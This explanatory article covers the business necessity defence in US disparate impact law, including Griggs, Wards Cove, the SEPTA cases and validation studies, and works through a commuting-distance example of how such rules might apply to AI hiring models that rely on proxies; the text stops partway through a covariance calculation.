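# Business necessity as a test for the evidence used in AI decisions

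## The three-step test for practices that disadvantage a group

Business necessity is a defence in United States discrimination law. An employer raises it when a hiring rule that looks neutral turns away more members of one protected group than of another. A protected group is defined by a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The employer can keep the rule by proving that the job requires it. The challenger can still defeat the rule by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets the same need with a smaller disparity between the groups. Lawyers call this burden-shifting because the burden of proof passes from the challenger to the employer and back.

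The main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a manager refuses to interview women for warehouse work. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one protected group more than another, whatever the intent. For example, requiring every warehouse worker to be at least five feet eight inches tall excludes far more women than men.

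Under the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers can use business necessity as a defense against claims of disparate impact, but not against claims of intentional discrimination. The act also lets workers recover compensatory and punitive damages if they prove intent, but not if they prove only disparate impact.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The disparate impact doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971); the phrase does not appear in the 1964 statute. The case concerned a power station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. Since 1955 it had required a high-school diploma from anyone starting outside Labor. In 1965 it dropped the racial restriction but extended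 the diploma rule to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor.

That September the company began letting existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better "inside" jobs by passing both the Wonderlic test, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Thirteen of the Black employees sued.

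The Court cited figures from outside the plant to show the size of the effect. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

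The Court of Appeals had ruled for the company because it found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. The justices accepted that the company may have meant well, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But they held that good intent did not make a requirement lawful if it had this effect and no link to the work. They reasoned that Congress wanted employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment", so the employer had to show that a requirement bore a "manifest relationship" to the job.

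Duke Power could not show that either requirement was related to job performance. It had adopted both without studying the question, and one vice president said the company had judged that they would generally improve the workforce. Yet white employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work in the better departments. Between July 1965 and November 1966, those without diplomas made up almost the same share of white promotions as of the white workforce.

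Duke Power also relied on a clause of Title VII that allows "professionally developed" ability tests. The Court agreed with the EEOC that the clause covers only tests related to the job. Employers could still use tests and prefer better-qualified candidates, and they did not have to hire anyone because of past discrimination. The Court did not decide whether an employer could test for the ability to do the next job up, because the company had made no case for that.

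### Who must prove what

Later decisions and the 1991 Act turned this into a fixed order of proof, which the EEOC has set out in guidance along these lines:

1. The challengers prove that a particular practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group, usually by comparing statistics. The employer may attack their figures or bring its own.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Courts have disagreed about how strong the justification must be.
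3. If the employer succeeds, the challengers can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The second step uses the word "proves", and courts divide the duty to prove into two burdens. A party meets the burden of production by putting forward some evidence, but meets the burden of persuasion only by convincing the judge. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of persuasion loses. This often decides disparate impact cases, because evidence about whether a hiring rule improves a workforce tends to be thin.

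In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, moved the burden of persuasion at the second step onto the workers. At the Alaskan salmon canneries in the case, Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while mostly white workers held the other jobs, nearly all of them better paid. The line workers offered that contrast as their proof of disparate impact.

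Five justices rejected the comparison with line workers and held that the people in the disputed jobs should be compared with the qualified people in the relevant labour market. At one cannery, 52% of the line workers were nonwhite, compared with 17% of new medical staff and 15% of new office staff. If nonwhite people made up no more than 17% of the qualified applicants for medical work and 15% for office work, the company's way of choosing among applicants had not disproportionately excluded them, regardless of how many line workers were nonwhite.

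The majority then made three rulings about proof. Workers had to tie the disparity to a specific hiring practice, and an unbalanced workforce was not enough by itself. The employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Any alternative practice had to be "equally effective" for the employer, taking its cost into account. Justice White, for the majority, argued that a heavier burden on employers would drive them to hire by racial quota. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that it was impossible to prove the disparity practice by practice on the facts of the case.

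Congress undid part of this in 1991. It declared that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protection, and it required the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity, defining "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. If the evidence on whether a hiring rule is necessary is evenly balanced, the employer now loses. On alternatives, Congress restored the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

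It kept the requirement that challengers identify a specific practice, with one exception. If they can show that the elements of a hiring process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. It also left in place the ruling that the comparison must be with qualified people in the labour market.

### Features, correlations and proxies

Duke Power's managers assumed that a diploma predicted better work. In statistical terms, they treated the diploma as a predictive feature, a fact about a person used to forecast an outcome such as job performance or loan repayment. Such forecasts rely on correlation, the tendency of two things to occur together. If workers with diplomas get good ratings more often than workers without them, an employer can forecast ratings from diplomas without knowing why the two are correlated.

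Sometimes the reason a feature predicts an outcome is itself the problem. A proxy is a feature that predicts partly or wholly because it is correlated with membership of a protected group. In the 1960 census figures for North Carolina, diplomas were correlated with race. If supervisors at a plant there marked Black workers down regardless of how well they worked, diplomas would predict ratings quite well even if schooling made no difference to the work, because the diploma would be standing in for race. An employer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that diplomas were a useful feature.

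A system that ranks job applicants or borrowers makes predictions from correlations in past records, sometimes using features that no person chose, so a search for its intent is unlikely to get far. Disparate impact law lets a challenger start from results and requires the firm that uses a feature to justify it, which is why the test interests people who ask what evidence AI systems may use. The EEOC, in *Title VII and AI* (2023), discussed how the existing rules might apply to hiring tools that use AI. AI agents, which gather information and take steps towards a goal with little human direction, make the matter harder because they may pick their own evidence. It is still unsettled whether the same test could govern such evidence in consequential decisions, meaning those that affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance or a similar good.

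### An example: commuting distance

Suppose an employer's records show that workers who live far away quit sooner, so it rejects every applicant who lives more than 10 miles from the site. Two racial groups, A and B, each have 400 otherwise qualified applicants. In group A, 300 live close enough to pass, compared with 200 in group B, where more people live on the far side of the city.

The pass rates are 75% and 50%, so the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.67. Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be, but the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their guidelines on employee selection. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would need a pass rate of 60% to reach 0.8, which is 240 people, or 40 more than passed.

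The EEOC has since been pulling back from disparate impact. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported a vote in October 2026, and *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) described a proposal to also drop decades-old hiring guidelines.

The four-fifths rule is crude, and the guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions. Its most obvious weakness is that a ratio does not reflect how many people applied. Tests of statistical significance take that number into account. A difference is significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. For the commuting rule, the overall pass rate is 62.5%, and the standard error of the gap (roughly, the size of the gap that chance would typically produce) is √(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or about 3.4 percentage points. Statisticians usually call a gap significant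 at about two standard errors, which chance would exceed about one time in twenty. The actual gap is 25 points, more than seven standard errors.

The ratio and the significance test can disagree, as two variations on the example show:

| Applicants per group | Group A pass | Group B pass | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
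| 40,000 | 30,000 | 29,600 | 0.99 | 3.2 |

With 20 applicants in each group, the ratio still falls below the four-fifths threshold, but the gap could easily be due to chance. In that case, the agencies may consider the rule's effect over a longer period or when other employers used it in the same way. With 40,000 in each group, a difference of one percentage point is statistically significant, but few people would call it a serious barrier. The guidelines therefore provide that a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

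The impact ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the employer prints the 10-mile rule in its advertisement, and 100 of the 200 distant people in group B never apply, while everyone in group A applies as before. Group B's pass rate becomes 200 out of 300, or 67%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.89. The employer now clears the four-fifths line, although the rule keeps out the same people. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if the employer's own actions discouraged one group disproportionately. A larger difference may not count if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates, so that the ratio exaggerates the effect of the rule.

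Suppose the employer makes up the difference later by hiring 60 people from each group after interviews, so that 15% of each group gets a job. Under the guidelines, the agencies would usually not challenge the commuting rule, because the process as a whole shows no disparity. A court could still examine the rule. The majority in *Wards Cove* acknowledged, citing an earlier decision, that a balanced final result is no defence for a particular practice that excludes more of one group at an earlier stage.

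Courts have no fixed threshold. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the statistics must be "sufficiently substantial" to show that the practice caused the exclusion, and that the employer may point out flaws in the data. Causation is easy to show in the commuting case because the rule alone rejects 100 people in group A and 200 in group B, so its effect doesn't have to be separated from that of an interview or a test score. With figures like these, the rejected applicants would very probably pass the first step, and the employer would then have to produce its records on who quits.

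## What an employer must show to justify a hiring criterion

The employer now has to prove that the commuting rule is job related and consistent with business necessity. A criterion is job related if it measures or predicts something that matters in that particular job. Business necessity concerns how much the employer needs the criterion and how high a standard it may set. Typing speed is job related for a court reporter, but an employer that demanded twice the speed anyone uses in court would struggle to show that it needed that speed. Congress defined neither phrase, and judges have read "business necessity" to mean anything from nearly indispensable to helpful.

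### Strict and lenient readings

The Fourth Circuit, a regional appeals court just below the Supreme Court, read business necessity strictly in an early case, *Robinson v. Lorillard Corporation* (1971). Until 1962, managers at Lorillard's plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, hired Black workers only into the four worst-paid departments. Seniority was counted by department, so a Black worker who later moved to a better one started again on entry-level pay, behind white colleagues who had joined the company on the same day.

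Lorillard's lawyers used "business necessity" and "business purpose" interchangeably in defending its seniority system. The judges held that a practice's business purpose had to be compelling enough to override its racial impact, and that the practice had to be necessary to run the business safely and efficiently. There also had to be no acceptable alternative that would serve the purpose equally well with less racial impact. The judges upheld an order that let workers transfer with their full seniority and keep their old wage until they earned as much in the new department.

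Few employers could pass such a test. Spiropoulos (1996), in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, describes many dropping job requirements to avoid being sued. *Wards Cove* relaxed the test in 1989. The majority moved the burden of persuasion and asked only whether a practice "serves, in a significant way, the legitimate employment goals of the employer". The practice did not have to be essential, but a flimsy reason was not enough, because employers could use one to hide discrimination.

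Congress rejected *Wards Cove* in 1991 without agreeing on a replacement. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a bill in 1990, arguing that the older standard pushed employers into quotas, and he threatened to veto the next one. The first House draft of 1991 required "a significant relationship to successful performance of the job", which is close to the *Wards Cove* wording. The first Senate draft required a "manifest relationship" to the work or to other behaviour important to the job. The compromise dropped both definitions. According to an official memorandum, the law's terms reflected the concepts in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Congress barred judges from consulting any other record of its debates.

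Those earlier decisions are inconsistent. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Court struck down minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards and wrote that a discriminatory practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer*, it said in a footnote that a ban on hiring methadone users would pass because it significantly served the employer's goals. Struebing (2016), in *Reconsidering Disparate Impact Under Title VII*, calls the memorandum "nearly tautological". Supporters of the strict reading and of the lenient one both claimed to have won.

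### A running test

The Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999) is the fullest attempt to settle the matter. The authority (SEPTA) runs public transport in and around Philadelphia. From 1991 it rejected transit police applicants who could not run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of the men and 6.7% of the women passed, an impact ratio of 0.12.

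Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, had designed the test. He rode the trains with officers for about 20 hours and questioned 20 experienced officers, who thought it reasonable to expect a colleague to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected that figure because he thought anyone could manage it. He first settled on an aerobic capacity of 50 (in millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute), then lowered it to 42.5 when he saw how few women would qualify. He used a 1.5-mile run in 12 minutes to measure that capacity, and did not expect officers to run that distance in that time on duty.

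SEPTA also tested its serving officers, and many failed. It promoted and commended some of them anyway. It had also hired a woman by clerical error after she failed the run, and she was repeatedly nominated for awards such as Officer of the Year.

After the lawsuit began, SEPTA hired statisticians, who found that fitter officers made more arrests and won more commendations. One of them testified that because the relationship was linear, any pass mark could be justified. The judges objected that an employer could then set the mark high enough to exclude nearly every woman and justify it with the same correlation. They held that a discriminatory pass mark must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question". They reasoned that if a connection with the job were enough, the words "business necessity" would add nothing to "job related". They also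 doubted that courts could defer to employers' views of a desirable worker, since those views may reflect old prejudices.

The Third Circuit sent the case back for more evidence, and a different panel heard it in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). This time SEPTA won, with a study of 12 job standards. People who passed the run met these standards 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for people who failed it. The women argued that a pass mark is not a minimum if some people below it can do the job. The majority replied that on this logic even a 1% chance of success would be enough to qualify, and took "minimum qualifications necessary" to mean "likely to be able to do the job".

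Judge McKee dissented, citing the officers who had failed the test over the years with no demonstrable harm to public safety, and the woman whom SEPTA had hired by mistake. Their records are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 5% to 20%, unless the 12 standards represented the job poorly. Sharf (1999), in *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision*, also quotes an account of an earlier study for a Florida sheriff's department with over 900 employees, which found no correlation between a 1.5-mile run and success as a police officer.

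### A criminal record as a predictor of risk

The 2002 ruling defined the minimum as a probability, which made the standard easier to apply to criteria unrelated to ability. Douglas El drove a minibus for disabled passengers under a SEPTA contract that barred anyone ever convicted of a violent crime. Within weeks of hiring him, the contractor found a 40-year-old conviction for second-degree murder, from a gang fight when El was 15, and dismissed him. El sued, arguing that the rule fell more heavily on Black and Hispanic applicants.

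In *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007), the Third Circuit found the phrase "minimum qualifications" awkward because El could plainly drive a bus, and SEPTA instead feared an attack on a passenger. The court held that a hiring rule must accurately, though not perfectly, separate applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not. No rule could be perfect, since another driver hired with a clean record had raped a passenger. El wanted employers to consider each applicant's circumstances, but the court allowed a blanket rule if it separated applicants accurately enough.

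SEPTA had little evidence about people in El's position. The government's figures on reoffending covered only the first three years after release. For later years, SEPTA relied on its expert, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, who wrote that the risk falls with each crime-free year. He added that the remaining difference from people with no violent record "might be small", but that criminology gave no good basis for calling it zero. The judges accepted a small difference as enough because the passengers were so vulnerable. They made clear that they had reservations and that an opposing expert could have sent the case to trial, but El had not hired one or questioned SEPTA's expert.

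El questioned eight current and former SEPTA employees about the policy. None could explain why some crimes brought a seven-year ban and others, including simple assault, brought a lifetime ban. The judges called this troubling but irrelevant, because Title VII "does not measure care in formulating hiring policies". An employer can therefore defend a criterion with statistics gathered for the trial, even if nobody remembers why it was adopted.

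Struebing thinks this leaves the threshold too low, since an employer can nearly always name some abstract risk. He wants courts to ask whether the benefits of hiring a person with a record are reasonably proportional to the costs. Spiropoulos, writing before both SEPTA cases, proposed a strict standard for most jobs and a looser one for jobs that carry great responsibility or special risks to the public. In 1999, the Third Circuit rejected a separate standard for safety, reasoning that an officer who endangers the public is already failing at the job. Even so, SEPTA won both cases on arguments about safety.

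An employer's chances depend heavily on which reading the judge adopts, as the commuting rule shows:

| Decision | What the employer must show | What that means for the 10-mile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit, *Robinson* | The practice is necessary, for a compelling purpose, and no acceptable alternative would do as well | Resignations threaten the business and nothing milder would reduce them |
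| Third Circuit, *Lanning* | The pass mark separates people likely to do the job from people who are not | Most people beyond 10 miles would soon leave |
| Third Circuit, *El* | The rule accurately separates acceptable from unacceptable risk | Distance marks out applicants whose risk of leaving is too high to accept |
| *Wards Cove* | The practice significantly serves a legitimate goal | The rule reduces resignations by a worthwhile amount |

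The 1991 Act ruled out the last row, at least in the Third Circuit's view. Lower courts elsewhere have moved towards both stricter and more lenient readings. Struebing contrasts a Florida court that called the defence "very narrow" in 1995 with a Rhode Island court that in 1996 asked only whether a practice was "reasonably necessary to achieve an important business objective". The Justice Department favoured a lenient reading in 2026.

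### Three ways to validate a criterion

Under all but the loosest of these readings, the employer needs evidence, usually from validation. *Alternatives to Challenged Employee Selection Criteria* (Lamber, 1985) describes a validation study as one that shows empirically that performance on a test is associated with performance on the job. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, set out how to do such a study, and the field still uses their terms despite the 2026 move to withdraw them. They cover any measure on which an employer bases an employment decision, including the commuting rule as well as written exams.

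The guidelines recognise three kinds of validity.

To establish **criterion validity**, an employer analyses the job, chooses outcomes that matter in it, and shows a statistically significant correlation between scores on the selection measure and those outcomes. "Criterion" here means the outcome, such as output or length of service, rather than the hiring rule. The employer can test applicants, hire them and measure their outcomes later (a predictive study), or test its current staff and compare the scores with their present performance (a concurrent study). The commuting employer would compare how far people lived from work when they joined with how long they stayed.

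**Content validity** means that the test is a sample of the work. The employer needs a job analysis showing that the test represents important parts of the job, but does not need a correlation. King and Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, describe a case about Cleveland's exam for firefighters, in which applicants dragged a 100-pound bag 70 feet. An appeals court accepted the exam because each event represented a firefighting task. Under the guidelines, an employer cannot use this route for general traits such as intelligence or personality, because tests of them are too far removed from the work itself. The commuting rule also lacks content validity, because living nearby is not part of the job.

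**Construct validity** concerns an underlying trait, which psychologists call a construct. The employer must show that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters in the job. Showing the second generally requires a correlation with performance. SEPTA defended its run this way, with aerobic capacity as the trait. The prison in *Dothard* made the same kind of argument, using height and weight as measures of strength. The Supreme Court answered that a prison that needs strong guards can test their strength. An employer that screens by commuting distance might say that distance measures commitment, but it would then have to show that people who live close by are more committed, which is not obviously true.

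A criterion validated in one workplace is not automatically valid in another. Davis had earlier found that an aerobic capacity of 42.5 predicted success among police officers in Anne Arundel County, Maryland. The 1999 judges gave this finding no weight because nobody had shown that the two jobs were comparable.

### How a validation study fails

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) did the most to set these demands. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to pass the Beta test of nonverbal intelligence and the Wonderlic. The company had simply adopted the national norm of 18 as the Wonderlic pass mark. Some white employees already in high-ranking jobs could not reach the pass marks, including one who scored 8 on the Wonderlic.

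Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent validation study. Plant officials carried it out without him. The study covered 105 employees in ten groups of jobs, and only four of the employees were Black. Two supervisors compared each employee with every other employee in the same group and picked the one who "did a better job". The psychologist then correlated the rankings with the test scores. The Beta test was significantly correlated with the rankings in three groups of jobs, and at least one form of the Wonderlic was in seven.

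The trial judge accepted this as proof, but the Supreme Court found four defects:

1. The results were an "odd patchwork". In some groups one form of the Wonderlic worked and the other, supposedly identical, did not, and nobody had analysed what skills the jobs needed.
2. The supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they had been judging.
3. Most of the jobs were near the top of their ladders, while the tests screened people for entry-level jobs.
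4. The people in the study were experienced and nearly all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

The second and fourth defects would count against almost any study. The first is a weaker objection than it looks, because with about ten people in each group, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant. Even a test that worked moderately well everywhere would probably produce a patchwork of significant and nonsignificant results.

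### What a validity coefficient means

A validity coefficient is the correlation between a selection measure and an outcome. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the measure gives no help in forecasting the outcome. Suppose the commuting employer has records on 200 past workers from before it adopted the rule:

| | Stayed a year | Left within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived within 10 miles | 70 | 30 | 100 |
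| Lived farther away | 50 | 50 | 100 |

For a two-by-two table the coefficient is called phi, the statistic that Albemarle's psychologist used. Multiply the two cells on one diagonal, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(70 × 50 − 30 × 50) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80) ≈ 0.20

The coefficient is 2.9 standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant. Its square is 0.04, which means that distance accounts for 4% of the variation in who stays. Based on the table, if the employer hired only people who lived close by, 70% would stay for a year instead of 60%, but half of the distant people it turned away would have stayed too. The gap in success rates between people who passed and people who failed was far wider in the SEPTA study. If equal numbers had passed and failed, the midpoints of the two ranges of success rates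 would give a coefficient of about 0.68.

With a large enough sample, even a tiny coefficient or gap in pass rates can be statistically significant. The guidelines set no minimum coefficient, but they call for close review when a large study yields a low coefficient and the test has a large adverse impact. The 1999 judges raised this concern about one of SEPTA's studies of arrests. In 2002 the Third Circuit replied that the coefficient was "sufficiently high to be statistically significant", but significance does not show that a coefficient is large.

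Psychologists get round the problem of small samples by pooling many studies. For years they relied on Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, which put tests of cognitive ability among the best predictors of job performance. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cut most of the figures:

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
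|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Researchers disagree about how to correct for the fact that employers see outcomes only for people they hired. Those people are more alike than the people who applied, which shrinks the correlation between a hiring criterion and job performance. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had taken the correction from predictive studies and applied it to concurrent ones, where it is usually much too large. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that the shrinkage in concurrent studies can be substantial, so leaving out the correction understates validity. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues pooled only studies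 from this century and found a correlation of 0.22 for cognitive ability. Whoever is right, even the highest correlation in the right-hand column accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance.

### When the outcome is wrong

A correlation between test scores and an outcome supports using the test only to the extent that the outcome is a good measure of job performance. Albemarle's supervisors may have ranked people by skill, friendliness or race, and the tests would have been "validated" against whichever of these they used.

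Suppose the commuting employer decides to use supervisors' ratings in place of resignations. It has 1,000 workers, 500 from each group, and they all do equally good work. But the supervisors are harsher on group B, and give a good rating to 80% of group A and only 40% of group B:

| Rated good | Within 10 miles | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 of 375 (80%) | 100 of 125 (80%) |
| Group B | 100 of 250 (40%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
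| Everyone | 400 of 625 (64%) | 200 of 375 (53%) |

The bottom row gives a coefficient of about 0.11, more than three standard errors from zero, but distance makes no difference within either group. It is only a proxy for group membership here, though an employer that looked only at the bottom row could report distance as a valid criterion.

Here the employer would catch the error by separating the results by group. The guidelines that the Supreme Court applied in *Albemarle* required this wherever it was technically feasible. But separating the results does not always expose an error. If supervisors instead marked down anyone who left promptly to catch the last bus, workers who lived far away would get worse ratings in both groups, and the separate results would seem to confirm the rule.

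Counting something concrete avoids relying on supervisors' opinions, but the count can still be a poor measure of how well someone does the job. SEPTA's statisticians counted arrests, and the 1999 judges pointed out that a good transit officer often calms a situation without making one. The second panel accepted arrests after the trial judge found that lost arrests had a significant effect on public safety. Resignations have the same weakness. If managers give group B the worst shifts, group B will leave sooner, and distance will predict resignations partly because of those shifts.

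### Validation and a model's accuracy score

Developers of machine-learning models instead report accuracy, the share of outcomes a model predicts correctly in records held back from its training. The commuting rule predicts that the 100 people who live close by will stay, which is right 70 times, and that the 100 who live far away will leave, which is right 50 times. Its accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Predicting that everyone will stay is also right 120 times. A criterion can thus have a significant validity coefficient and still be no more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

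Accuracy can make a useless model look good when an outcome is rare. If 95% of workers stay, a model that predicts everyone will stay is 95% accurate without using any facts about them. An accuracy score means little unless it is compared with the score of the simplest possible guess.

Testing a model on held-out records improves in one way on the method of Albemarle's psychologist, who calculated his correlations from a single set of employees and never checked them on anyone else. Skipping that check is risky when a model can search thousands of features, because some patterns will turn up by chance. But the held-out records come from the same source as the training records. If supervisors rated group B harshly, their prejudice affects both sets, and a model that learns it will score well. A validation study that follows the guidelines has to start from the job and establish which outcomes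 matter in it, whether the raters judged them fairly, whether the people studied resemble the applicants, and why the pass mark sits where it does. A developer can produce an excellent accuracy score without asking any of these questions. Neither method by itself explains why a correlation holds.

Both also depend on records of people the employer hired. Once it adopts the 10-mile rule, the employer stops collecting evidence about distant workers, so its figures of 70% and 50% stay the same. If the city opens a railway line the following year and distant workers begin to stay as long as everyone else, the employer won't be able to tell from its own records.

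## Whether a correlation is enough, or must be explained

The commuting rule has a real counterpart. Evolv, which sold employers software for predicting which workers would quit, found that the distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It left distance out of its model because housing in American cities is often segregated by race. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described the case to the EEOC and added that other companies had kept using distance. If one of those companies were sued, its first defence would be that distance predicts which workers will quit.

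### Passing by construction

Solon Barocas studies machine learning and Andrew Selbst is a lawyer. In an influential law review article, Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that Title VII "would appear to bless" much of data mining, which means searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something. With the detail they gave the EEOC, the argument runs like this:

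1. The employer picks an outcome that matters in the job, such as staying for a year. If the outcome is irrelevant to the job, the defence fails however good the statistics are.
2. Judges apply one of the lenient readings of business necessity, so it is enough that the model is job related.
3. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can show this through criterion validity, for which a statistically significant correlation is enough.
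4. Data mining is a search for exactly such correlations. Developers keep the patterns that predict the outcome and throw away the rest, and no employer would bother to use a model that predicted nothing.

The employer therefore already has the evidence for its defence when it starts using the model. The challengers' main response at this step is to show that the correlation is spurious, meaning it came from chance or bad data.

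Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Models that are not good enough have learned from prejudiced or patchy records and make worse forecasts as a result, so the law can in principle deal with them. Models that are too good accurately reflect an unequal world. If people who live far from work do quit sooner, and group B lives farther out on average, the forecasts are right and group B still loses more jobs.

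The second premise is an assumption, and the Third Circuit would not accept it. In 1999 the court held that a linear correlation did not justify whatever pass mark the employer chose. But a stricter court mostly requires stronger predictions, which a better model can provide. A large firm can also satisfy the third premise easily, because its sample is big enough to make even a tiny coefficient statistically significant. The law review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes dropping significance tests for this reason, in favour of a flexible test of reasonableness tied to the essential functions of the job.

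One objection to the fourth premise, from *Albemarle*, is that a pattern among past employees may not hold among applicants, but challengers seldom have the data to show that it doesn't.

### Predicting by detecting the group

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) replied with the judgment of an invented court in Zootopia, the city of animals in the Disney film. The police department there trains a model on thousands of facts from its personnel files, including home addresses and favourite songs, to predict how each applicant would score on an accepted index of police performance. The officer in charge deletes the species column first. The department used to hire carnivores and herbivores in proportion to their numbers, but with the model it hires almost only carnivores. Both sides in the case agree that the model's scores are correlated with performance, and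 nobody can say why.

The lower courts rule for the department, much as Barocas and Selbst would predict. The supreme court reverses, and four officers, whom both sides accept as representative, show the reason:

| Officer | Diet | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

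The correlation between score and performance is about 0.45, higher than the 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues found for structured interviews, but the score reflects only diet. Charles performs three times as well as Amy and gets the same score. A model that looked only at home addresses could produce the same four numbers, because lions don't live in Little Rodentia. The judges suspect that the model infers the deleted column and then predicts performance from it. An employer that used the column openly would be guilty of disparate treatment, and the judges see no reason to excuse one whose model infers it first.

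Under their rule, an employer whose model has a disparate impact must explain the correlation as well as report it. The employer carries this burden because it holds the data and chose the model. The rule covers only models derived by an algorithm, on the theory that people who design hiring rules can give their reasons. That theory looks optimistic after *El*, where SEPTA's own staff could not explain its policy.

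No real court has adopted the rule. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, the lack of an explanation currently has no legal weight under either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Grimmelmann and Westreich find some support in existing practice. A federal bank regulator's 1997 guidance on credit scoring called for variables with an "understandable relationship" to creditworthiness. Two of the three kinds of validation also supply a reason, since a work sample resembles the work and a construct study names the trait that connects the test to the job. The third kind, criterion validity, can rest on a correlation alone.

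They prefer a causal explanation but say it is not "absolutely required". They leave open what else would be enough, and arithmetic is one possible answer.

### Splitting the correlation

Covariance measures how far two things occur together. For two yes-or-no facts, it is the share of people for whom both are true, minus the share one would expect if the facts were unrelated. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

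Cov(near, stay) = average covariance inside each group + covariance between the groups' averages

The first part measures whether, among people of the same group, those who live near stay more often. The second arises only because one group both lives nearer and stays longer.

In the commuting example, each group has 400 people, and 75% of group A and 50% of group B live within 10 miles. Suppose the employer hired all 800 people before adopting the rule and can see who stayed a year.

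In the first case, 80% of group A and 60% of group B stay, regardless of how far away they live. Perhaps managers give group B the worst shifts. Of the 500 people who live near, 240 from group A and 120 from group B stay, which is 72%. Of the 300 who live far away, 80 from group A and 120 from group B stay, which is 67%. Distance therefore appears to predict who stays.

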